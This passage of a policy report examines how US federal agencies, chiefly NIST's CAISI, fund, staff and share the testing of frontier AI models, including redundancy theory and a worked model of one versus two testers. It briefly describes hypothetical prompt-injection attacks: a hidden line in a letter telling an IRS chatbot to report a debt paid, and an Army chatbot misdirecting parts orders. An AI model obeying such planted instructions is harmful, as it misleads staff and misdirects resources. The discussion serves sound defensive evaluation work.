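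Separating agent security from agent identity makes sense, but the two overlap in practice. An attacker who hijacks an agent gains its permissions, so good identity controls limit the damage when security fails. NIST says CAISI received about 400 responses to its request. Some of those respondents probably had to make similar points to the laboratory a few weeks later.

### Testing before an agency buys

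Agencies can use USAi, the GSA's platform, to try chatbots, coding assistants and document summarisers before adopting them. Under its March 2026 agreement with the GSA, CAISI will help the agency choose benchmarks, interpret the scores and test models in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines for testing a tool before use and develop ways for agencies to measure how it performs afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

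The GSA says the agreement will help avoid duplicated effort and lower costs, Hansen reports. A common checklist could help with both, because agencies wouldn't each have to write their own. But unless the GSA also shares its test results, every agency will still have to run the tests. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman didn't respond to questions about the agency's current evaluation practices or whether it planned to publish its assessments.

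CAISI seems to favour teaching agencies and companies to test for themselves. Stevie Bergman, who leads its applied systems work, spoke at a conference in May about equipping AI adopters to judge which system suits their purposes, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). CAISI's budget is also too small for it to test every product for every office.

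Agencies also need permission to test, since a supplier's ordinary terms may forbid it. In March the GSA was circulating a draft clause for AI contracts on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose terms it has already negotiated. The clause would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. FedScoop couldn't tell whether the tests planned with CAISI would cover the ideological bias that Trump has ordered agencies to avoid. If they don't, someone else will have to test the same products for that bias.

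The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the general rules. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Under M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before use, with tests that reflect the real-world results they expect. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights, benefits or safety. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may query it and examine the output, or give the supplier test data to run. In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, on contract terms meant to keep language models truthful and ideologically neutral.

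These rules make each agency responsible for the AI systems it uses. That is sensible, because a tester at another agency can't answer for a bad benefits decision. But the rules also encourage duplicate testing, since an official who must vouch for a system has good reason to repeat another agency's tests.

The Defense Department has its own test system, which starts with developmental testing in controlled settings and moves on to operational testing in realistic ones (Pistillo and Stix 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*). In 1983, Congress created a separate office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee the operational stage.

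### One chatbot, three agencies

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Army all buy the same chatbot. The VA wants it to answer veterans' questions about disability benefits. At the IRS it will summarise taxpayers' letters for staff, and Army mechanics will use it to search maintenance manuals and order parts. Some test results could serve all three, but others could not:

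| Test | Could the agencies share one result? |
|---|---|
| General reading and writing ability | Yes, for the same version with the same settings |
| Security of the cloud service | Mostly, as agencies already reuse each other's approvals of cloud services |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Mostly, unless an agency changes the instructions or safeguards |
| Resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions | Partly, since the danger depends on what the chatbot can read and do |
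| Accuracy in the job | No, because benefits rules, tax letters and repair manuals need different questions |
| Effect on the people who use it | No, because veterans, tax staff and mechanics will use it differently |

Three separate tests of the chatbot's general ability would be duplication in GAO's narrow sense, or very close to it. The case for sharing results is strongest there, provided the first agency records the version and settings it used. Suppliers update their products often, so a score for the spring version may be a poor guide to the autumn one.

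The IRS, the VA and the Army could all borrow the methods CAISI developed with its imitation office suite to test whether their chatbots can be hijacked, but each would have to try the attacks on its own set-up because the risks differ. A dishonest taxpayer could hide a line in a letter telling the IRS chatbot to report that the debt is paid, and an employee who reads only the summary might believe it. The Army's chatbot can place orders, so the same trick could send parts to the wrong base. The VA's chatbot would be less exposed if it drew its answers solely from official web pages.

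NIST's outline describes this as the difference between verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, so agencies that give a supplier the same specification can share the result. Validation checks whether the system suits its intended use, so testers need to know the use, the setting and the organisation's needs. Responsibility is hard to assign because the developer understands the model but may never learn how a customer uses it, while the customer knows the work but lacks the developer's technical insight.

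NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has been working on methods for the later, more specific tests. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) uses model tests, deliberate attacks and field trials to examine how systems behave when people use them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The pilot drew on annotated conversations and testers' questionnaires (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The VA could use that kind of evidence to find out whether veterans understood the chatbot's answers, which a benchmark wouldn't measure.

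### Medical AI at the FDA

The FDA generally regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and reviews it for that use. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The agency reviewed a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients with the disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it. Because the study took place in clinics like those that would use the product, the results reflected the patients and photo quality as well as the software.

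A test of the underlying model can't supply this evidence, partly because the meaning of a positive result depends on who the patients are. A program might catch 90 per cent of cases of a disease and correctly clear 90 per cent of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 270 of them and 70 healthy people, so about four in five alarms are right. When the same program screens a population where only 10 in 1,000 people have the disease, it flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so only about one alarm in twelve is right.

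Doctors' behaviour matters too, because some will check every alarm and others will start to ignore them. Testing the model used in such a product would not show CAISI how a hospital's doctors respond. CAISI's work would still be useful to the FDA in a narrower way. If CAISI found that hidden text in a document could hijack a particular model, the makers of every medical product built on that model would need to know.

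### The preference for private standards

A common testing standard would help agencies trust each other's results, but federal policy discourages NIST from writing one and imposing it. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from private consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standards instead must explain why to OMB.

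OMB's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, tells agencies how to apply the federal preference for voluntary consensus standards when they buy and regulate. It also requires consensus bodies to be open and balanced, follow due process and allow appeals. The reasons for the preference are mostly practical, since companies know their products and would rather meet one standard than a separate one for each agency. One concern is that large companies can afford to send more people to the committees.

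The 1995 act also gives NIST the job of coordinating public and private work on checking products against standards, with the aim of removing unnecessary duplication. That duty long predates the anti-duplication clause in H.R. 9363, a bill now before Congress. NIST also leads a working group that coordinates agencies' part in AI standards work. In its standards slides, NIST describes government agencies as "one set of stakeholders among many".

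NIST can influence AI standards but has little control over them. Under the International Organization for Standardization's definition, a standard needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body. AI 800-2, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has neither, so it is only guidance. NIST does research before a standard exists, sends experts to the committees that write it, and helps people use it. Its staff contribute to more than a dozen international AI projects, including a series on testing AI that has two parts on deliberate attacks. One staff member edits a planned format for reporting AI incidents.

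Reaching consensus takes time, and NIST says that people in the field want some AI standards as soon as possible but also want a wider range of experts to take part. NIST is trying to meet both demands with a pilot called Zero Drafts, which produced the outline on testing. NIST gathers comments, writes as complete a draft as it can, and submits it to the committee that represents the United States in the relevant international group. If that group accepts the project, NIST will have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor.

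Even if NIST's proposed standard succeeds quickly, two agencies could both follow it fully and still produce test scores that can't be compared. NIST considers methods for testing AI ready to standardise, but it doesn't expect the standard to prescribe particular methods because they are changing so fast. It also says that the datasets for testing, and the procedures for certifying that a product meets a standard, need more scientific work before they can be standardised.

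## Money, staff, computing power and clearances: what limits government testing

To test a frontier model, an agency needs money, specialists, computing power, access to the model and enough time to study it. Testing for some dangers also requires a secure room and people with clearances. A second agency would have to pay for some of these again but could share others at little extra cost.

### CAISI's budget

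Published figures for CAISI's annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million, depending on whether they include a temporary award. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for full funding of NIST, Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* describes the sum as "up to" $10 million.

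The higher figure includes half of a separate $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to agencies' technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) dates the award to July 2024, and IFP spreads it over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. IFP calls it a loan, while Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Either way, it isn't yearly income, so $15 million is a reasonable estimate of what CAISI had to spend in 2026, but the centre can't count on the same amount in 2027.

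For 2027 the administration wants to raise CAISI's funding from a base of $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. Gates and Szakal (2026), in their June slides, *NIST Budget Update*, put the total at $28 million. The difference seems to be one of accounting. Both documents put NIST's total AI budget at $73 million, but the slides seem to measure the increase from the $56 million that Congress enacted, while the submission first adds almost $1 million to that amount for inflation.

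The money would come out of a shrinking agency budget, as the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, including a 35 per cent cut to its biotechnology work. Congress may not agree, and Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) said the president's proposal was likely to change significantly.

Another agency normally needs its own appropriation to test models. It could instead pay CAISI to do the work under the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another. IFP considers this a useful stopgap, but too small to fund even a limited version of the centre.

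### The comparison with Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* from October 2026, that is about $89 million. The size of the gap depends on which CAISI figure goes underneath:

| CAISI figure | Amount | British funding as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation plus half the modernization award | $15 million | Almost 6 |
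| Base in the 2027 budget submission | $11 million | About 8 |
| 2026 appropriation alone | $10 million | Almost 9 |
| 2027 request | $27 million | A little over 3 |

Transformer uses the $15 million figure for CAISI and puts the British budget at "almost six times" that amount. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives CAISI's budget as $10 million and calls that about one-eighth of the British budget. At October's exchange rate, the fraction would be closer to one-ninth, so the reporter may have used an older rate or rounded.

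These ratios don't compare exactly the same work. The British institute also studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and how society can withstand AI's effects, and it gives grants to outside researchers. But it also has priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which its annual funding figure almost certainly excludes.

The gap is likely to widen unless Congress approves the increase. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute but did not say how many years the money would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's funding to about $142 million a year, 14 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

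Output is harder to compare. DSIT, the British science department, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI, which has a smaller budget, had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but one model can go through several evaluations in areas such as hacking and biology. Neither count shows how thorough the tests were.

### Staff and pay

NIST lists 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026 but doesn't separate CAISI's. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, along with policy and operations teams, and Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. If that ratio refers to technical staff, CAISI has roughly 30. If it covers all staff, CAISI's total could be higher. The 34 new positions in the 2027 request might come close to doubling CAISI's staff.

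NIST expects to pay most of the new specialists $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP thinks CAISI needs to offer more, and uses $195,200 in its cost model, which is near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Senior researchers and team leaders would need special pay above that scale. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee, including benefits and overhead, at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if CAISI spent nothing on computing or outside experts.

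The planned jobs include five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking, but none has biology in its title. CAISI would presumably keep borrowing biologists from other agencies, which the TRAINS taskforce was meant to allow.

CAISI's hiring rules also limit who it can recruit. It required US citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that summarised a February 2026 version of CAISI's careers page. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so the citizenship rule excludes them regardless of pay.

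Staff are the hardest resource to share, because a specialist testing a model for the NSA can't test another for CAISI at the same time. Agencies can lend experts to each other so that several offices benefit over time, but two permanent teams need two sets of salaries and recruit from the same small group of specialists.

### Changes of leadership in 2026

CAISI had three heads between April and July. Chris Fall took over after Burns was removed in April and left after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 21, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and Raman was running it alongside the rest of NIST.

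It has also become less clear who directs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information's White House source blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

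Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. If the move takes three senior people away from running tests, testing could also suffer, because the centre is so small.

Other staff have left too, but ABC News doesn't name them or say how many. A funded post produces no tests while it is vacant. NIST has allowed time for hiring in its request, which budgets for 25 full-time years of work from the 34 new positions in 2027.

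### Computing power

Modern tests let a model work on a problem for a long time, trying different approaches and using software tools. Each attempt uses computing power, so a tester with little money may stop too early. Britain's institute warned in July that cheaper tests can understate the danger of a model's hacking abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

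The 2027 request doesn't list CAISI's spending on computing separately. IFP sets computing at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $1.8 million a year in its $26 million plan for a limited CAISI and $5.7 million in its $84 million plan for a fully equipped one. Those sums could be too low if the British warning is right, because a tester that lets a model work ten times as long on each task needs roughly ten times the computing budget.

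Two agencies can share machines, but each run still uses computing time, so they save money only by sharing results or dividing the tasks. The Energy Department has supercomputers that CAISI might borrow. Anthropic's offer of computing power would also help the budget, but testers would then rely on a company whose model they are judging.

### Classified facilities and cleared people

For some tests, writing the questions or marking the answers requires classified information. The testers need clearances, and the model has to run on computers approved for classified work. CAISI's agreements allow such testing, but its 2027 budget request has no separate line for secure rooms or clearances, and NIST doesn't publish how many of its testers are cleared.

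Building a secure centre from scratch would cost far more than CAISI has. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. It estimates that the centre would cost $155–275 million to set up, which is 14 to 25 times CAISI's $11 million base, and $67–155 million a year to run. These figures cover the whole centre, not the secure part alone.

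Sharing could save a great deal here, because the NSA and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories already have secure buildings and cleared staff. A CAISI tester with the right clearance could run a test at one of these sites instead of waiting for NIST to build its own secure building. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearances, though they may still require extra checks for particular programmes.

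Agencies that share a building may still not be allowed to share test results. If the NSA classifies a finding, CAISI's uncleared staff can't use it to improve their own tests, and a developer may have too few cleared engineers to act on it. The government could then pay for a second, unclassified test mainly because it can't circulate the results of the first.

### Access to the model and time before release

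Access to a model costs an agency little money but can take a long time to arrange. IFP notes that CISA, which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview weeks after its release. On June 17, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency had received full access about a week earlier but still had no clear guidance from the White House. CISA had belonged to TRAINS, a taskforce chaired by CAISI, since 2024, but its membership evidently hadn't given it access to the model.

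Britain's institute tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. A minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that few other organisations had that chance, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The British government's testers had therefore examined the newer models by about the time CISA got full use of the older one.

Agencies could share access to unreleased models if their agreements with developers allowed it. One contract could name several federal testers and set the same security rules for all of them. Developers have a reason to resist, because every extra copy of an unreleased model, or account that can use it, is another target for thieves.

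Time is different because more funding can't extend it once a developer has set a release date. Under EO 14409, the government gets at most 30 days. Two agencies can both use the full 30 days if they have access from the start. If one has to wait for the other to finish, each might get only 15, which is a problem for hard tests that need long runs.

### How many assessments the money could buy

NIST's target for CAISI in 2027 is four published reports on frontier models with the base budget, or eight with the increase. That works out to $2.75 million of the total budget per report with the base budget and about $3.4 million with the increase. A test costs less than this, because the budget also pays for standards work and unpublished evaluations.

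CAISI had finished about 40 evaluations by May 2026, which suggests a lower average cost. If they took two years at $15 million a year, they cost at most $750,000 each on average. Some may have been narrow tests of a single danger.

A rough estimate from the bottom up falls between the two. Suppose that a full assessment covers hacking, biology, chemistry and the model's safeguards, and needs:

- eight technical staff for three months, at IFP's $350,000 a year each ($700,000)
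- 1,000 tasks with ten attempts at each, and $20 of computing per attempt ($200,000)
- 20 outside specialists for 50 hours each at $200 an hour, and $100,000 to grade their work ($300,000)

That makes $1.2 million. Only the staff cost comes from a published estimate, and the other figures are round numbers chosen for illustration. A repeat test of the model's successor could reuse the tasks, take the same staff one month and skip the trial with outside specialists, for about $430,000. If CAISI spends half its budget on testing, it could afford either of the following each year:

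| Annual budget | Full assessments | Or repeat tests |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4 | 11 |
| $15 million | 6 | 17 |
| $27 million | 11 | 31 |

Five American developers have announced agreements with CAISI. If each released two major models a year, and CAISI gave one a full assessment and the other a repeat test, the work would cost about $8.2 million. That is more than half of $15 million, and it doesn't include testing any Chinese models.

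Computing costs could change the answer most. At $200 an attempt instead of $20, a full assessment would cost $3 million, and the $15 million budget would pay for only two. The staff estimate could also be too high or too low. IFP expects good tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which would make repeat assessments cheap. That seems optimistic for hacking tests, because models have improved so fast that a hard test can soon become too easy to show which models are better.

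Deadlines also limit testing. The full assessment takes 24 months of staff time, so finishing it within a 30-day window would require 24 people at once, perhaps most of CAISI's technical staff. Releases from two developers in the same month would overwhelm the centre. CAISI can do some of the work early by preparing its tasks in advance, but it has to pay people to do that before it knows which model it will use the tasks to test.

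CAISI needs money to meet NIST's target of four public reports a year, but it also needs permission to publish them. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt to its reports, according to ABC News.

### More money or more sharing

Agencies can save staff and money by sharing tests and tools. IFP expects CAISI to work with the Energy and Homeland Security departments to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which would let it hire fewer specialists. CAISI is also supplying GSA with tools and advice on testing methods. Both agencies can use the same software, so they don't have to pay for it twice.

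But sharing won't produce many more specialists or much more computing time. NIST spends about $45 million a year on AI outside CAISI. Moving a quarter of that to CAISI, along the lines IFP suggests, would roughly double its base funding to $22 million. That is still less than IFP's limited plan calls for, and it would leave the Information Technology Laboratory with less money for its own tests and standards. Merging CAISI with the NSA's testers might free more, but the NSA's budget is secret, so nobody can calculate the saving from public documents.

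Most people who have estimated CAISI's needs want a much larger budget, whichever agency it belongs to. IFP's full plan costs $84 million a year. Representative Obernolte has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and bills in Congress propose both smaller and larger increases. These estimates come from people who already favour a stronger centre, and Obernolte admitted at the House committee's vote that nobody could yet know exactly how much it needs. The evidence supports some increase more strongly than any particular total, because even under the cheaper assumptions above, CAISI would struggle to keep up with five developers.

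More money would help less with limits on access and time. A larger budget for CAISI wouldn't have given CISA access to Mythos Preview any sooner, but an agreement covering both agencies might have.

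## When a second tester helps and when it wastes money

Money the government spends on a second testing body can't go to the first, so the case for having two depends on what they could find or prevent that one better-funded body could not. Scholars have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly with buses, missiles and guards in mind.

### Duplication as insurance

The political scientist Martin Landau challenged the traditional view in public administration that duplicated work is wasted work in a 1969 essay, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The essay opens with an emergency landing on a flight he took. The plane had a rudder problem, but the pilot could compensate with other features of the plane. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

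His first argument is about probability. Suppose an agency misses one danger in ten. If a second agency is just as good and its misses are unrelated to the first's, both will miss the same danger only one time in a hundred. With three such agencies, the figure is one in a thousand. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, contrasts this with a process that has no backups. If 100 steps must all go right, and each does so 99 per cent of the time, the whole process works only 37 per cent of the time. Landau admitted that the cost of making a system fail-safe "may be prohibitive", but thought large gains in reliability could often be achieved cheaply.

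The second argument is about learning. Landau treats every plan as an experiment, and an organisation that follows only one plan has nothing to compare it with. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected". The blog's later post gives the example of the Defense Department, which was paying an average of over $400 million per rocket launch and only learned how high that was when SpaceX showed that a launch to low orbit could cost under $100 million. Similarly, if a lone AI tester finds nothing dangerous in a model, the model may be safe or the test may be weak, and nobody has a second result to check.

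Jonathan Bendor applied the idea to transport agencies. His *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980) described American public services as monopolies and set out the rival view that some duplication can make a programme more reliable. The blog Farnam Street quotes an example from his later book, *Parallel Systems* (1985), of a car with two independent brake circuits, either of which can stop the car.

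By that standard, few federal bodies can serve as an independent backup for CAISI. CISA mostly uses other people's results, and the government biologists who help CAISI grade its tests aren't independent of it. The NSA comes closest, but only for tests of hacking.

### How a second guard can make things worse

Unlike brakes, agencies know about each other, which can change how they behave. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could mean less security. One cause might defeat all the guards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. Each guard might also work less hard because the others are there, and managers who feel well protected might take more risks.

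Two agencies that test AI models with the same public benchmark will both miss whatever it leaves out. Each may also cut a difficult test short because it assumes the other will run it. A developer might release a riskier model because two agencies have tested it, even if neither did so thoroughly.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. Extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit, as Sagan acknowledged.

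*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) made the point about slackening more precise. Earlier theorists had treated agencies' behaviour as fixed. In Ting's mathematical model, a political superior decides how many agencies should work on a task, and the agencies then choose their own policy or level of effort. A second agency can help when the agencies' aims differ from their superior's. It is less useful if even one agency broadly shares the superior's aims, and several agencies that rely on each other can achieve less than one would alone. A superior who can take the job away from an agency may not need a second one.

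The value of a second tester depends largely on whether officials can trust the first. If CAISI's leaders want accurate results and have the means to get them, a second tester adds less. If they might play down a finding to please the industry or the White House, a second tester could add more, but only if it is free of the same pressure. CAISI and the NSA both answer to the president, so pressure from the White House could bias both. Congress, a court or a foreign institute would be a better safeguard.

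### Coordination instead of merger

The law professors Freeman and Rossi think "redundancy" is misleading because it covers several different arrangements (*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, 2012). Two agencies may have the same job, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust. They may do similar work on different products, or have different missions but share a task. In the most awkward arrangement, several agencies can each veto an action. CAISI and the NSA are closest to the antitrust case when they test hacking ability. CAISI and the Energy Department's nuclear experts have different missions but share a task. No AI tester has a veto, because developers don't need a federal tester's approval to release a model.

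Shared work can waste money, confuse companies and let each agency blame the other. It can also bring in more expertise and insure against one agency's failure. Freeman and Rossi argue that careful coordination can reduce the harms without losing the benefits. They say merging the agencies may only move their disputes inside a single agency.

A good example of coordination between agencies is a joint rule on cars by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the highway safety agency, NHTSA. The two formed joint technical teams, pooled their data and examined each other's computer models. NHTSA revised parts of its model after seeing the EPA's research, but each agency kept its own model. Two AI testers could do much the same by exchanging tasks and results while keeping separate methods.

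The example also shows a risk, because the agencies agreed on common inputs to reduce discrepancies, and an error in one of those would have misled both. Coordination can therefore remove some of the independence that made two agencies worth having. Freeman and Rossi also accept that a powerful agency may dominate a joint decision, with much the same result as if it had acted alone. They expect shared responsibility to make agencies watch each other more closely, which is the opposite of Ting's worry. In *The More the Merrier*, a response to their article, Biber (2012) thinks the answer depends on the agencies' goals, professional cultures and political surroundings, and calls for much more empirical research.

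### What kind of second tester

Whether a second tester is worth its cost also depends on how officials will use its results. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, a paper on military planning, ask whether the two units are alike and whether the government needs all their output or only the best. The answers give four types, and each has a counterpart in AI testing:

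| Type | Military example | Counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Alike, only the best output counts | Parallel communication lines | Two teams run the same tasks with the same tools, in case one run fails |
| Alike, all output counts | More armoured divisions | Two similar teams test different models in a busy month |
| Different, only the best output counts | Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles | Two teams give a model different tools, and officials go by the higher score |
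| Different, all output counts | Fighter planes and anti-aircraft guns | Two teams attack safeguards in different ways, and the developer repairs every flaw |

The third row matters when testers measure what a model can do. A low score may only mean that the team gave the model poor tools, so the higher of two scores is usually the better guide. A second team adds least in the first row, because a single team could repeat its own run for less money.

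Blanken and Lepore also warn that duplication often has nothing to do with need. In the 1950s the Air Force and the Army each developed a medium-range missile, and a general said the two were about as alike as "the Ford and the Chevrolet". Agencies like larger budgets and missions, so an agency's request for its own AI testing programme is weak evidence that the programme would find anything new.

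### A worked example

A simple model shows how fixed costs and independent methods pull in opposite directions. Suppose that any testing body must pay $4 million a year for managers, secure computers and agreements with developers before it tests anything. It then spends *x* million dollars on testing. Its chance of finding a given flaw is:

0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.3*x*))

The number e is about 2.718. The part in brackets rises quickly with the first few million dollars and then levels off, because testers find the easy flaws first. The 0.7 is the chance that the body's methods can detect the flaw, so the chance of finding it can't exceed 70 per cent, however much the body spends. All the numbers except e are invented for illustration.

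A single body with $10 million has $6 million left for testing after its fixed costs. Since e^(−1.8) is about 0.165, it finds 0.7 × 0.835, or 58 per cent, of flaws. If two bodies split the money, each has only $1 million left for testing and finds 18 per cent. If we assume for now that their methods are independent, the probability that both miss a given flaw is 0.82 × 0.82, or 67 per cent, so together they find only 33 per cent.

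With $20 million, the result reverses and two bodies find more flaws than one. A single body has $16 million for testing and finds 69 per cent of flaws, which is almost its limit. Two bodies have $6 million each, and each finds 58 per cent. The chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.42 × 0.42, or about 18 per cent, so together they find 82 per cent.

The two arrangements perform equally well at a budget of about $14.2 million. Below that, a second body's fixed costs take money that the first body could still use well. Above it, the first body has little left to gain from doing more of the same. CAISI had about $15 million for all its work in 2026, but the similarity between the two figures isn't meaningful, because a different guess about fixed costs would change the $14.2 million figure.

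If the two bodies became less diligent, their advantage over a single body would shrink. But at $20 million, each could waste more than two-fifths of its testing money before the two together did worse than one diligent body.

### When both testers have the same blind spots

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. AI testers read the same papers, hire from the same small group of specialists and often start from the same benchmarks. CAISI is also supposed to spread good methods through the government, which should improve weaker tests but will make them more alike.

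If the two bodies use exactly the same methods, neither can detect a flaw that the other can't, so together they can't find more than 70 per cent. The second body only adds attempts at the flaws both can detect. A single body could have bought those attempts with the same money, so the second body's fixed cost is wasted. In the "half shared" column below, the two bodies have the same blind spot for half of all flaws and independent ones for the rest.

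| Total budget | One body | Two, independent methods | Two, half shared | Two, same methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 58% | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| $15 million | 67% | 70% | 66% | 61% |
| $20 million | 69% | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| $30 million | 70% | 89% | 80% | 70% |

At $15 million, the advantage of a second body is so small that it would disappear if the two bodies shared a third of their blind spots. At $20 million, it would not disappear until they shared about nine-tenths.

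The benefit in the table comes from the second method, which doesn't have to belong to a second agency. If a single body paid the $4 million once and divided the rest of its budget between two teams with independent methods, it would find 66 per cent of flaws with $10 million and 87 per cent with $20 million. Both figures are higher than any in the table for the same budget.

That is a strong argument for variety inside one organisation, but it holds only if the variety lasts. Two teams under one director may come to share assumptions, and a director short of money may close the team that seems to repeat the other's work. Secrecy is another obstacle, because an unclassified centre can't freely use tasks drawn from classified intelligence. A second agency makes more sense when it has information, people or legal protection that the first can't obtain.

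### False alarms

A second tester also adds false alarms. Suppose each body wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models, independently of the other. If officials act whenever either body flags a model, a safe model gets through only if both clear it, which happens 90.25 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The rate of false alarms almost doubles, from 5 to 9.75 per cent.

In a hypothetical year, two of 20 new models have a serious flaw. With $20 million, one body would catch 1.4 of them on average and raise 0.9 false alarms. Two independent bodies would catch 1.7 and raise 1.8 false alarms, or about three extra false alarms for every extra flaw caught. Officials might accept this if the flaw could help someone make a biological weapon and a false alarm meant a week of checking. They would feel differently if every alarm took a product off the market, as happened to Mythos and Fable for more than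 two weeks after the disputed jailbreak.

They could instead wait until both testers agree. False alarms would then fall to 0.25 per cent, but the two bodies would catch only 34 per cent of flaws, half as many as one body with the same budget. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same trade-off in choosing projects. An organisation accepts more projects, both good and bad, when any one of several people can approve them than when all must agree. *Redundancy in Decision-Making Systems* shows how to choose the number of votes required to make a wrong decision least likely. That number would suit AI testing only in the rare case where a missed danger and a false alarm did equal harm.

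A better rule may be to let either tester report a flaw and have the other try to reproduce it. Repeating a known attack is usually much quicker than discovering one, so the second body could rule out many false alarms without running its own full test. It would also need less money, but it would no longer look for flaws the first had missed.

### The burden on developers

A second test also takes up developers' time, because their engineers must connect the model to another set of tools and answer another agency's questions. The release may slip if the tests run one after the other. Even if they run together, the release has to wait for the slower one. If two testers each finish on time in 80 per cent of cases and their delays are unrelated, both will finish on time in only 64 per cent of cases.

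Each tester also needs access to the unreleased model, and perhaps to the details of its safeguards. If the chance of a leak from one agency were 1 per cent a year, the chance of a leak from at least one of two equally careful agencies would be almost 2 per cent. A leak could seriously harm the public as well as the company, because a thief might obtain a version without safeguards.

The evidence on how overlapping agencies burden companies comes from other industries. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly. Coordination can lower these costs. Freeman and Rossi describe an agreement among nine US agencies that deal with power lines on federal land. It replaced separate decisions with a lead agency and a single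 environmental record. Agencies that test AI could similarly send developers one shared set of questions while running their own tests.

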